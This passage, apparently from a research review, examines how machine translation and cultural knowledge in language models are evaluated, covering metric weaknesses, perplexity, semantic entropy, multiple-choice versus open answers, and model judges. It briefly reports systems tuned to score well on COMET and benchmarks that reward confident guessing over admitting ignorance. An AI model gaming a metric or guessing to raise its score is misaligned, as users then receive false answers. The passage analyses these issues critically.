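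Wu and colleagues then had 17 models translate the same source texts. GPT-4o-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, at 33.19%, followed by Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 33.53% and GPT-4o at 33.61%. Seed-X-PPO-7B, a small translation model from ByteDance, had the highest, at 83.99%. They report that leading models have rates at or near zero on older test sets.

These rates overstate how often modern models hallucinate in general, because the set includes only source texts that some model had already failed on. The 5,435 cases amount to roughly one in 3,000 of the original translations. Failures were most frequent for texts under 50 characters, where the rate was still about 0.24%. The older sets contain failures of older systems, which newer models can be expected to avoid, and future models will probably avoid the failures in HalloMTBench too.

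Its scoring also has a weakness, because the three judges, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were among the 17 models tested, and two of them finished in the top three. Wu and colleagues defend the judges by showing that they agreed with the linguists on 93.68% of added information and on at least 99.86% of the other types. But this check used only confirmed cases that the judges had already flagged, so it can't be used to measure how often they flag a sound translation or what they missed among the 16 million.

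Hallucinations occur naturally so rarely that a corpus average would hide them even if the metric worked perfectly. If 0.24% of translations were hallucinated and COMET-22 gave each of them 0 instead of, say, 0.85, the average would fall by about 0.002. Lavie and colleagues estimate that two systems' scores need to differ by 0.017 for an 80% chance that human raters would confirm a significant difference.

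### Idioms, specialized terms and smaller languages

A metric that rewards closeness to the source can misjudge idioms, because the most literal translation is often the closest match. *MT Quality Evaluation in the Age of LLM-based MT*, a document by Vashee from the translation company Translated, gives the example of the English phrase "Break a leg!" CometKiwi scored the word-for-word Italian version, which would baffle an Italian actor, at 0.82 and the correct idiom, "In bocca al lupo!", at 0.43. Vashee chose the example to illustrate the fault, so it doesn't show how common the fault is.

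*Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compares automatic metrics with expert judgment more systematically. Experts marked errors in 60 translations of Galen, a physician who wrote in ancient Greek and used medical and philosophical terms with no simple modern equivalent. COMET's scores had a correlation of 0.60 with the experts' scores, so a linear relationship would account for about 36% of the variation. BERTScore's correlation was higher, at 0.75, but fell to 0.43 when the researchers compared rankings instead of raw scores. A few very poor translations could produce this gap by raising the raw-score correlation even if the metric ranked the other translations poorly.

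Automatic metrics can also understate large differences between systems. In *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026), human scores for three systems translating into Fongbe, a language of Benin, ranged from 1.03 to 2.20, while BERTScore ranged only from 0.832 to 0.884. For Hausa, automatic metrics ranked Claude first, while humans preferred GPT-4o. The study's figures contradict its claim that BLEU and humans agree perfectly on Fongbe. Both ranked Gemini first, but BLEU ranked Claude second, while humans ranked GPT-4o second by a margin of 0.02. With only three systems, this swap lowers the rank correlation from 1 to 0.5.

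Learned metrics may disagree with one another in languages that are rare in their training data. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) compared different metrics' scores for the same paragraphs. Scores from CometKiwi and xCOMET, two metrics in the same family, had a correlation of 0.79 for Czech to Ukrainian and 0.03 for English to Bhojpuri. For this reason, the organizers added chrF++, a simple count of matching characters and words, to the Bhojpuri ranking.

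### What metrics still do well

Defenders of these metrics can argue that they still rank whole systems well, as BLEU did in the 2018 contest. The 2025 WMT campaign tested them on whole systems and on single translations. The middle column below gives the share of system pairs that each method ranked in the same order as human raters. The last column gives the same share for pairs of translations of one source text, with ties included.

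| Method | Pairs of systems | Pairs of translations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| YiSi-1 (compares word vectors) | 0.795 | 0.558 |
| chrF (matches characters) | 0.783 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | 0.772 | 0.553 |
| BLEU | 0.767 | 0.543 |
| COMET-22 | 0.701 | 0.539 |

These are averages over 14 language pairs. The best metrics ordered systems correctly nearly four times in five, which is useful to a developer comparing hundreds of versions. They were much less reliable on single translations. Ricardo Rei, one of COMET's creators, told Vashee that COMET still works well for comparing language models segment by segment, but the last column gives that claim only limited support.

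COMET-22's poor result surprised Lavie and colleagues, because learned metrics had beaten the older ones in recent years. They suggest that harder, longer texts and a wider range of languages may be responsible. Another cause is that some developers tune their translation systems to score well on COMET. When the researchers removed the systems most likely to have been tuned this way, COMET-22's agreement with humans rose from 0.709 to 0.770 on a closely related measure, while BLEU's hardly changed.

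Learned metrics did better in *Open Machine Translation for Esperanto* (2026), where COMET and MetricX agreed with human judgements much more closely than BLEU did, although neither had been trained on ratings of Esperanto translations. Esperanto takes most of its vocabulary from European languages, which may have helped. But on 11 African language pairs that Lavie and colleagues describe, most metrics' rank correlations with human scores were below 0.4, and for Portuguese to Emakhuwa, a language of Mozambique, the figure was around 0.1.

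The other part of the defence is that targeted tests can find faults that averages hide. CoDrift and HalloMTBench do this for detached and invented text. *HAT* (Chatterjee, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a much larger resource, a collection of 350,959 samples across 38 language pairs in which professional translators marked the exact hallucinated words. With labels like these, a developer can report the rate of invention separately and keep the average for ranking. However, such a test covers only the faults its makers thought to collect, and a set of invented facts would not include a literal Italian translation of "Break a leg!" WMT kept human ratings as the standard for judging metrics in its 2026 campaign, which added languages including Kazakh, Ligurian and Northern Sámi.

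## Scoring by likelihood

A likelihood-based metric needs neither a reference answer nor a rater, only a language model that can assign probabilities to text. The most common one is perplexity. A model reads the answer one token at a time and gives each token a probability based on the tokens before it. For an answer with tokens w₁ to w_N:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σᵢ ln p(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

If the model gave every token a probability of 1/8, the perplexity would be 8, the same as for a choice among eight equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means that the model assigned the text a higher probability per token.

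Probable text is usually fluent, so perplexity is good at catching garbled output, but it is only indirectly related to truth. "Canberra" is a probable word after "The capital of Australia is" because many documents contain that sentence, and a popular misconception can be probable for the same reason. Perplexity also does not measure whether an answer suits its readers.

### One false word in a hundred

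Suppose a 100-token answer about Australia gives the capital as Canberra, and the model assigns that token a probability of 0.5. Someone replaces it with "Sydney", which has a probability of 0.02. If the probabilities of the other tokens stay the same, the perplexity is multiplied by:

(0.5 / 0.02)^(1/100) = 25^0.01 ≈ 1.033

The false word raises perplexity from 8 to 8.26, or about 3%. Replacing five harmless words with synonyms half as likely would raise it by 3.5%, so a threshold strict enough to reject the false answer would also reject a true one with slightly unusual wording. In a 500-token answer, the false word would raise perplexity by only 0.6%.

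A developer could look for the least probable token instead of taking an average. This would catch "Sydney" here, but it would also flag rare surnames, technical terms and words from other languages. In an English story set in Bangladesh, *tong er dokan* would score as less likely than "coffee shop".

### When the default is more probable than the local detail

In the Australian example the false word was at least the less probable one. With cultural errors it can be the other way round, because some societies produce far more of the training text than others. Bayes' rule shows how this happens. When a prompt mentions Bangladesh, the odds of a tea stall against a coffee shop are:

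P(stall | Bangladesh) / P(coffee shop | Bangladesh) = [P(stall) / P(coffee shop)] × [P(Bangladesh | stall) / P(Bangladesh | coffee shop)]

Suppose that characters in the training text meet in coffee shops 200 times as often as at tea stalls, and that one in 10 of the tea stall scenes is set in Bangladesh but only one in 1,000 of the coffee shop scenes. A Bangladeshi setting then raises the probability of a tea stall relative to a coffee shop by a factor of 100, but the coffee shop is still twice as probable. A model that had learned these frequencies perfectly would give the coffee shop story a lower perplexity, even though it is the worse story.

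Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, measured this kind of default in Arabic. They collected 20,368 names of people, foods, drinks, places and other things associated with either Arab or Western culture. They also took 250 sentences from social media that clearly called for an Arab item, and blanked the item out. One sentence, in translation, reads "What the world spoils my Arab cooking skills will fix, today I made", followed by the blank. For each sentence t, they compared the probability of every Western item b with that of every Arab item a:

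Cultural Bias Score = (number of pairs in which P(b | t) > P(a | t)) / (number of pairs)

An ideal model would score close to 0% on these sentences. The models averaged between 40% and 65%, about the same as on sentences with no cultural cue. Models trained only on Arabic also scored high, and most multilingual models scored higher. Putting a few Arab examples before the sentence lowered the score for most models, while a tag with just the word "Arab" had little effect.

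Naous and colleagues interpret the results as a noticeable preference for Western items. But a model that ignored culture would score about 50%, so the figures are stronger evidence that the models failed to use the context than that they favoured the West. The scoring of names with several tokens may also add noise, because the researchers averaged the tokens' probabilities, and the end of a rare name is often easy to predict once the beginning is known.

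To look for the cause, the researchers trained simple word-counting models on six collections of Arabic text. The model trained on Arabic Wikipedia had the highest score, mostly because so many of its articles cover Western subjects. Those trained on local news and tweets had the lowest scores. A developer who treats Wikipedia as high-quality training text may therefore be strengthening the default.

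The language models in that study are now several generations old. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) give more recent evidence that common associations can override a prompt, although they didn't test culture. They wrote 2,925 questions, each with a short biography that fits two similar scientists and a final fact that rules one out. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2% across eight setups of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models, where guessing would give 50%. In many cases, the model answered correctly when asked only about the deciding fact.

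Another 500 questions covered everyday choices, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but people usually walk such short distances. Gemini got 3.6% of these questions wrong and DeepSeek 36.4%. The researchers designed the questions to have tempting wrong answers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often the models err in ordinary use.

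Hu and colleagues also prove that the more common association scores higher under certain assumptions. The main one is that the details of the prompt don't shift the odds between the two candidates, which sets the last factor in the formula above to 1 and nearly assumes the conclusion. They accept that a model can avoid the problem if its training text often discussed the two candidates together. English text that does this for Bangladeshi tea stalls and coffee shops is probably scarce.

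### Why a well-calibrated model makes errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why likely text can be false. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a large body of text by minimizing the average of −ln p, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The paper shows that this produces false statements even if the training text contains none.

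Their argument uses the model as a classifier. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid ones from the training text and half are random plausible errors. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. If |V| is the number of valid statements, then:

error rate ≥ 2 × (misclassification rate) − |V| / |E| − δ

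The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the share of the training text that lies above the threshold and the share of the model's output that does. Training tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, scaling the probabilities above the threshold up or down would reduce the loss.

The factor of 2 comes from two kinds of mistake. If the classifier accepts an error, the model generates that error with a probability above 1/|E|, at least twice its weight in the test. If the classifier rejects valid statements, the model has to put about as much probability below the threshold as the training text does. Valid statements are too few to account for much of that probability, so most of it falls on errors.

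Birthdays illustrate the problem because a model can't work them out from other facts about a person, and each person has 364 wrong dates. Kalai and colleagues estimate the error rate from the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If many items appear only once in a sample, many more probably don't appear at all.

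The guarantee is weaker than this rule of thumb because the full bound subtracts 2/364 and (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. For a perfectly calibrated model, this leaves 7.7% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

A custom described on only one web page is similar to a birthday, at least when the model can't guess it from a wider pattern. But the theory doesn't cover the coffee shop. Its proofs assume that everything in the training text is valid, so a Western default that is common there can't count as an error. *Innovation* (2026) makes a related point about an earlier version of the theory, which defines a fact as a statement that the source of the training documents could produce. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that models repeat mistakes from their training data, but they leave this out of the formal analysis.

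They also reject the common claim that hallucination is inevitable. A program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of ordinary text.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Later stages of training could teach models to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine used this scoring. The exception, WildBench, gives partial credit for admitting ignorance.

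They propose a penalty for wrong answers, stated in the question itself. If a wrong answer costs L points and the model has a probability p of being right, then:

expected score = p − (1 − p) × L

The expected score is above 0, the score for "I don't know", only when p is greater than L / (1 + L). A penalty of t / (1 − t) therefore sets the threshold at t. The last column below shows the expected score for a guess that is 60% likely to be right.

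| Threshold t | Penalty L | Expected score at p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give an example of how accuracy alone can mislead. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong and GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors.

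They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models. Each model answered twice and abstained if it judged its answers inconsistent. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% to 14% of the questions, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, but with a stated penalty of 1 point, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30.

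### Replies to the proposal

Xing objects in an essay for The Conversation that companies have little commercial reason to change even if the benchmarks do, because users want confident answers and checking certainty takes extra computing power. Kalai and colleagues concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question.

Researchers have also tested whether models respond to a stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but without the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by answering nothing. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) gave 11 leading models penalties of up to 100 and found that they almost never abstained. Some of its questions were school mathematics problems, which strong models seldom need to skip. Still, if a right answer earns 1 point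 and a wrong one loses 100, a model should answer only if it is more than 99% sure.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested open models with Kalai and colleagues' wording and found that a larger reward for abstaining hardly changed how often the models abstained. It also cites a test in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%. Other work it reviews suggests that an explicit instruction to abstain has more effect than the size of the penalty.

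These results show that stating the rule isn't enough, though they don't undermine the arithmetic. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses an equivalent rule for training and notes that it gives a model an incentive without ensuring that the model can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

Hu and colleagues' scientist questions pose another challenge, because the model made many of its errors even though it had the relevant facts. This weakens the idea that hallucination mainly reflects missing knowledge. The finding is compatible with the wider theory, which also allows for errors by models that are poorly suited to a task, such as counting letters.

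The main difficulty with cultural errors is different, because "I don't know" is a sensible reply to a question about a birthday but an odd one to a request for a story. A model could write the coffee shop scene with high confidence without ever triggering a penalty for false statements.

### Semantic entropy

The best argument for scoring by likelihood is that a model's probabilities contain information about whether it is right. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) grouped answers from Google's Gemma 3 27B by the model's confidence and found a correlation of −0.97 between confidence and error rate across these groups. Even without a stated threshold, Gemma tended to abstain when its confidence fell below about 39%.

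Semantic entropy uses this information while avoiding perplexity's sensitivity to wording. It works as follows:

1. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of words.
2. A program groups the answers by meaning, usually by checking whether each of two answers implies the other. "Canberra" and "It's Canberra" go into one group.
3. The program estimates the probability p(c) of each group c. The simplest estimate is its share of the answers.
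4. It calculates the entropy, H = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c), and flags the question if H is high.

If all the answers mean the same thing, H is 0. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, it gave three different dates, all wrong. Each date forms its own group with a probability of 1/3, so H is ln 3, or 1.10, the highest possible value for three answers. The method would catch this hallucination without the true date.

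*The Illusion of Progress* tested perplexity and semantic entropy on two small models, sampling ten answers per question for semantic entropy. The table shows AUROC calculated against the language-model judge's labels, not ROUGE's.

| Model and dataset | Perplexity | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, NQ-Open | 0.700 | 0.742 |
| Llama, SQuAD | 0.687 | 0.705 |
| Llama, TriviaQA | 0.789 | 0.832 |
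| Mistral, NQ-Open | 0.584 | 0.729 |
| Mistral, SQuAD | 0.500 | 0.701 |
| Mistral, TriviaQA | 0.627 | 0.707 |

Semantic entropy did better in every case, and perplexity did no better than guessing on one dataset. Even with the best result, 0.832, a sound answer looked more suspicious than a false one in about one of every six pairs. Semantic entropy also requires the model to write ten extra answers to each question.

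The method fails when a model is consistently wrong, a weakness that Alansari and Luqman attribute to uncertainty-based detectors in general. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it always answered 2 or 3, when the correct answer is 1. With only two groups, H can't exceed 0.69, so these ten wrong answers look more trustworthy than the three birthdays. *CalibraRL* (2026), which studied models that answer from retrieved documents, also found many wrong answers with a confidence above 0.8, and an average gap of 0.318 between confidence and accuracy.

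A model may be uncertain or consistently wrong about a poorly documented culture. If it has no strong associations with the culture, its answers will probably vary, and semantic entropy can flag them. But if it defaults to details from a better-documented culture, it may give the same wrong answer every time. For example, ten stories set in Bangladesh could all include a coffee shop, and the resulting low entropy would be taken as evidence that the detail is right.

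Variety can also make the score misleading when a question has many good answers. If someone asks what a family might serve at an Indonesian wedding, ten answers naming different, locally appropriate dishes would score ln 10 (2.30), the maximum for ten answers, while ten identical answers naming a dish that no Indonesian family would serve would score 0.

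## Multiple-choice and label accuracy compared with open answers

Test designers can avoid the problem of many good answers by asking multiple-choice questions with one right option and a few wrong ones. A program only has to check which letter the model chose. The result doesn't depend on a judge's taste, and a developer can easily compare a model's scores for Indonesia and Greece.

Marking written answers is hard even when they are only a few words long. In the contest *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026), language models answered questions about everyday life in more than 30 pairs of languages and cultures. The organizers counted a short answer as right only if it exactly matched a local person's answer after a program had removed accents and reduced some words to their basic forms. They gave no credit for similar meaning, because a croissant for breakfast is not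 the same as cake. But when one team had people check its Persian answers, their scores were 18 percentage points higher than the automatic ones.

Closed questions can also produce the same ranking of countries as open ones. In *BLEnD*, Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested 16 models on 16 countries and regions in both formats and found a correlation of 0.98 between average scores on multiple-choice questions and on short answers in English. A developer who just wants to find out which countries a model performs worst on may need only multiple-choice questions.

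### How BLEnD and CulturalBench work

For BLEnD, native speakers wrote 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work, such as what preschool children usually eat as a snack. At least five people from each country or region then answered them. In the multiple-choice version, the right option is the most common answer from that country, and the wrong options are answers from other countries. The most common answer had an average of only 3.16 votes out of 5, so people from the same country often gave other answers too.

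For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to write questions from their own experience and revise them until they were difficult for a model. One question is what Singaporeans use to reserve seats, and the answer is a packet of tissues. Five people from the region checked each question, and the researchers kept it only if at least four agreed on an answer. This left 1,696 of more than 3,000 questions, covering 45 countries and regions.

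### What happens without the options

In the 2026 contest, which used an extended version of BLEnD, GPT-4.1 averaged 92.7% on multiple choice and 59.5% on short answers. On English questions about Morocco, it scored 84.9% and 43.4%. The real gaps are probably smaller, because exact matching rejects some good short answers and the organizers removed multiple-choice questions that had more than one right option. The organizers based the main results on new questions because some systems had perfect scores on parts of the 2024 set, which suggested that the set was in the models' training data.

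In the hard version of CulturalBench, Chiu and colleagues show a model one of four options at a time and ask whether it is true or false. The model gets credit only if it judges all four correctly. OpenAI's o1 scored 89.6% on the multiple-choice version and 61.4% on the hard version, while the human baseline was 92.4% on both. The researchers suspected that models were guessing from the options. To test this, they picked the option whose vector was closest to that of the country's name, without using the question. This method scored 40.4%, compared with 25% for random choice.

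Part of o1's drop is to be expected, though, because all four judgments must be correct. A model that judges each statement correctly 88.5% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right in 61% of cases (0.885⁴). The lower score therefore doesn't prove that o1 had been guessing. *Macaron* (2026) gives clearer evidence for weaker models. Many open-weight models beat chance on its multiple-choice questions but scored only about 50–55% on true/false statements about the same cultural scenarios, where chance is 50%.

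Newer models also do worse without answer options, even on plain facts. Suzgun, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries*, asked six chatbots with web search about the day's news in both multiple-choice and open-answer formats. When the chatbots had to write the answer, accuracy fell by 11 to 13 percentage points for the best systems and by 16 to 17 on average.

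Bhagat and colleagues turned the cultural knowledge behind the errors in the models' Indian stories into a quiz, and the models answered 77% of it correctly in English on average. The models could often recognize the right custom when asked about it but still get it wrong in a story, where no question prompted them.

### The Igbo study

About 30 million people in southern Nigeria speak Igbo. For their test CAB-Igbo, presented in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) wrote 296 questions about Igbo food, festivals, kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals, and native speakers checked each one. Every question has a multiple-choice version with four options and an open version, without options, in which the model has to explain the answer in two to four sentences.

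Each wrong option in CAB-Igbo represents a particular misunderstanding. For example, the proverb *E kechaa n'obi eke na mkpuke* means that people share resources first according to the extended family and then the nuclear family. The "Western default" option for this proverb is that "resources must be strictly divided into equal individual portions" regardless of family hierarchy. This option replaces the Igbo family order with Western individualism, so choosing it shows which assumption the model made. Other wrong options attribute Yoruba or Hausa customs to the Igbo, apply a stereotype about Africa as a whole, or describe only the surface of a custom.

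A model can choose correctly by looking for the option that puts the extended family first, or by rejecting the three that sound wrong. It has to know the order to explain the proverb without options to choose from.

The researchers tested eight models with prompts in English, in Igbo, and in a mix of the two. An Igbo linguist scored the open answers to 59 of the questions, 1,415 answers in all. On these questions, GPT-4o mini chose the right option 87.0% of the time but gave a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best model, chose the right option 97.2% of the time and gave a fully correct explanation 26.0% of the time. None of the other six gave a fully correct explanation more than 4.5% of the time.

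The linguist classed 93% of the open answers in English as primarily hallucinations and only 4% as correct, so poor Igbo was not the main cause of the errors. Yet on the full set of multiple-choice questions in English, seven of the eight models chose the right option at least 96% of the time. The eighth left many answers blank because its reasoning used up the word limit. In Igbo, several models wrote much worse, and the smallest ones often repeated the same words. Cultural accuracy hardly changed for most models because it was already close to zero, but Gemini's average rose from 0.24 out of 2 in English to 0.78 when the whole prompt was in Igbo.

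Blind guessing can't explain the gap between the two formats. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest with a success rate of g, then:

score = k + (1 − k) × g

With four options and no clues, a model would guess 25% of the answers it didn't know correctly, so GPT-4o mini's 87.0% would imply that it knew about 83% of the answers. If it knew only the 2.3% that it could explain, it would have to have guessed about 87% of the rest correctly. So either the options contained strong clues, or the model recognized many correct answers that it couldn't explain, or the linguist marked the explanations too strictly.

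The options probably did hint at the right answer. The Western default for the proverb reads like a caricature, and someone who knew nothing about the Igbo might well reject it. *KALAHI* (Montalan, Ngui and colleagues, 2024) has subtler wrong options in its test of 150 everyday situations in the Philippines. In one, a grandmother holds out her hand to a nine-year-old at a family reunion. The right response is to press her hand to one's forehead, and a wrong one is to shake it, which would be fine in many other countries. Llama 3.1 8B chose the right option 96.3% of the time on CAB-Igbo's English questions but only 44.0% of the time on KALAHI, where Filipino validators averaged 89.1%. The comparison is imperfect because KALAHI is in Filipino and infers the model's choice from the probability of each option, much as perplexity does, instead of asking for a letter.

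### An automatic judge on the same answers

Uzor and colleagues also had Gemini 2.0 Flash score the other seven models' answers, and compared its scores with the linguist's on 1,238 answers. Both scored from 0 to 2. The weighted kappa in the table gives more weight to two-point disagreements than to one-point disagreements.

| Criterion | Weighted kappa | Identical scores | Human average | Judge average |
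|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language quality | 0.83 | 90.9% | 1.49 | 1.58 |
| Fit to the situation | 0.26 | 22.1% | 0.77 | 1.56 |
| Cultural accuracy | 0.11 | 59.8% | 0.05 | 0.57 |
| Cultural depth | 0.10 | 59.9% | 0.05 | 0.51 |

The judge was about as good as the linguist at telling fluent from broken Igbo, but their ratings of whether the content was true were very different. The low kappa for cultural accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the linguist gave nearly every answer 0, which makes kappa unstable.

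The averages are more informative, since the judge's was about ten times the linguist's. The linguist gave more than 0 to at most 5% of the answers, but the two scores differed on 40% of all answers. The judge must therefore have given more than 0 to over a third of the answers that the linguist scored 0. If the linguist was right, the judge was much too lenient, which would fit with Claude Opus 4.7's low recall on the sentences from *JuICE*.

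### How much strict marking could explain

The marking rules were strict, so some partly correct answers didn't count as correct. An answer earned 2 points for cultural accuracy only if it was completely accurate and specific to the culture, and a linguist who was unsure between two scores had to give the lower one.

However, this explains very little of the gap, because hardly any answers received partial credit. GPT-4o mini averaged 0.062 over 177 answers, or 11 points in total. Its four fully correct answers earned 8 of those points, so only three others can have scored 1. Counting these three as correct would raise its result from 2.3% to 4.0%. The other 170 answers scored 0, the score for answers that are blank, fabricated or completely incorrect.

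More likely, the linguist gave 0 too readily. It would be surprising if 96% of GPT-4o mini's answers had nothing right in them. One CAB-Igbo question, for example, quotes in English a proverb that a child hangs his bag at the height his hand can reach, and asks what lesson it contains. A model could probably say something sensible about that without reading anything about the Igbo.

The scores also provide less information than four separate criteria should. Cultural accuracy and cultural depth had identical scores on all 1,415 answers. Uzor and colleagues argue that an answer can't show real depth if it rests on a false premise. This is reasonable, but an answer can also be accurate and shallow, and the linguist never scored one that way. The scores for fit to the situation look almost as mechanical. GPT-4o mini's average of 1.023 is exactly what it would be if its four fully correct answers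 each scored 2 and all the others scored 1.

The study had only one human rater, so it is unknown how many of the zeros another Igbo speaker would have given. The researchers acknowledge this and plan to use two raters in future.

The automatic judge gives a more generous estimate. Its average score for GPT-4o mini's cultural accuracy was 0.67, which means it rated at most 34% of the answers fully correct, still more than 50 points below the model's 87.0% on multiple choice. The disagreement matters more for GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The judge's average of 1.11 would allow up to 56% of its answers to be fully correct, while the linguist accepted 3.4%. A large gap would probably remain under fairer marking, but it could be much smaller than the headline figures.

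Some of the remaining gap would arise because explaining why people follow a custom takes more knowledge than picking out the right description of it. The models were also older or smaller, and current models may well explain Igbo customs better. But the multiple-choice test could show almost no improvement, because scores on it are already near perfect.

### Right labels for the wrong reasons

Classification tasks have a similar weakness, because a model can choose the right label without understanding the text. *Beyond Metrics* (Ochieng, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) gives an early example, using models that are now long out of date. The study used 3,719 WhatsApp messages from two health groups for young people living with HIV in Nairobi's informal settlements. The messages mixed English, Swahili and Sheng, a local slang. Seven models labelled each message as positive, negative or neutral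 and explained their choice.

One message was "Hi guys meeting yetu imekuewaje", which asks how the meeting went. All seven models correctly labelled it neutral. But Llama-2 translated *imekuewaje* as roughly "it's okay" or "it's all good", and Mixtral interpreted it to mean that someone had organized the meeting. Only GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo interpreted the question correctly.

Mistral-7b ranked first by F1, just ahead of GPT-4. But when Ochieng, who speaks the languages, studied the explanations for 261 messages, she found that Mistral-7b often mistranslated the Swahili. For example, it translated a message from someone who was bored and going to bed as "I have not found it yet". The GPT-4 models translated much more reliably and were better at finding the rare negative messages.

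Mistral-7b could still come first because 3,501 of the messages were neutral, and it labelled those best. The researchers used weighted F1, which averages the F1 for each label in proportion to how common the label is. A program that called every message neutral would have scored about 0.91.

Another message shows that a good translation may not be enough either. "Kama hauko shule shindaapo" literally tells people who are not in school to stay there. Kenyan readers understood it as a put-down telling people without schooling to keep out of the discussion, and labelled it negative. GPT-4 translated the words correctly but interpreted them as neutral advice. Llama-2 interpreted the message as sadness that the school had closed, and so chose the right label. Label accuracy would count Llama-2 as right and GPT-4 as wrong, although neither recognized the insult.

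The explanations are imperfect evidence, since a model may give a reason that had no influence on its choice of label. But anyone who relied on Llama-2's explanation to learn what the message meant would have been misinformed.

### Faults in the questions

Closed questions also reflect the mistakes and omissions of the people who write them. Uzor and colleagues point out that BLEnD asks what the main Thanksgiving dish is in Northern Nigeria and how people there celebrate Halloween, although the communities concerned celebrate neither holiday. A model that named a dish would be inventing a custom. These items probably affect only the short-answer version, because Myung and colleagues dropped a question from the multiple-choice version if annotators from any country had marked it as not applicable.

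That filter also removes customs that are missing from even one of the 16 countries and regions, and the researchers had already left out questions that could apply to only one place. The remaining questions are about how different countries do the things they all do, such as eating breakfast. They are good for comparing countries but cover little of what makes a culture distinctive. CAB-Igbo's questions, by contrast, are specific to the Igbo, but each has the same right answer for the two Igbo states named in its prompts, so the test can't measure whether a model knows how customs differ between them.

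A multiple-choice test also can't reveal a model's error unless someone included that error as an option. Myung and colleagues examined GPT-4's wrong short answers and found that it had made up a famous Azerbaijani basketball player called "Ruslan Cfrov". For West Java, it often answered questions about food with *seblak*, a well-known local dish, whatever the occasion.

Open questions reveal such errors only if the scoring method can detect them. Montalan and colleagues also had models write open answers to KALAHI's questions and compared these with written references. Falcon 7B, which barely beat chance on multiple choice, did better on BERTScore than the top multiple-choice model. The researchers state that KALAHI doesn't automatically detect hallucinations or culturally inappropriate answers, and recommend that people also check the output.

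The paper's example shows why the check can be difficult. A parent who is not rich asks what to do about an eight-year-old with severe flu, and Llama 3.1 recommends taking the child to a hospital. Filipino reviewers flagged this as culturally inappropriate because many families couldn't afford it and would think of rest and fluids first. A doctor might still prefer Llama's answer because the parent called the flu severe.

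## The case for language models as evaluators

Human readers are slow and expensive, so many researchers use a language model to score written answers. They argue that a model judge compares meanings instead of words. It could accept "Over cha at the tong they started talking" as a tea stall scene, even though the sentence shares almost no words with the reference. It can also grade a story that has no reference, in any language it handles well, and give a reason that a developer can check.

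Using language models instead of people as evaluators can save a lot of money. *FActScore* (2023), which introduced a method for checking long answers, estimated that human evaluation of 12 models would have cost $65,000.

Language models are now the most common judges of many kinds of generated text, at least in English. According to the survey *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), this is partly because an influential early study found that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time on English chatbot answers. Norman and colleagues later found about the same raw agreement on MT-Bench, but much lower agreement after correcting for chance (kappa). Little of the evidence comes from other languages. The survey found 650 papers on language-model judges in the main archive of language-processing research, and only 33 of them used judges in multilingual settings or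 for languages with little digital text.

The three main methods are easiest to compare on one answer. Suppose someone asks a model what happens when a guest brings a wrapped present to a birthday party in Indonesia, and it replies: "The host thanks the guest and opens the present at once. The scent of jasmine gives the room a peaceful mood." *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) gives the norm that Indonesians don't open gifts as soon as they receive them, so the first sentence contains a thin error. The second contains a thick error because jasmine is linked with funerals.

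### Entailment checking

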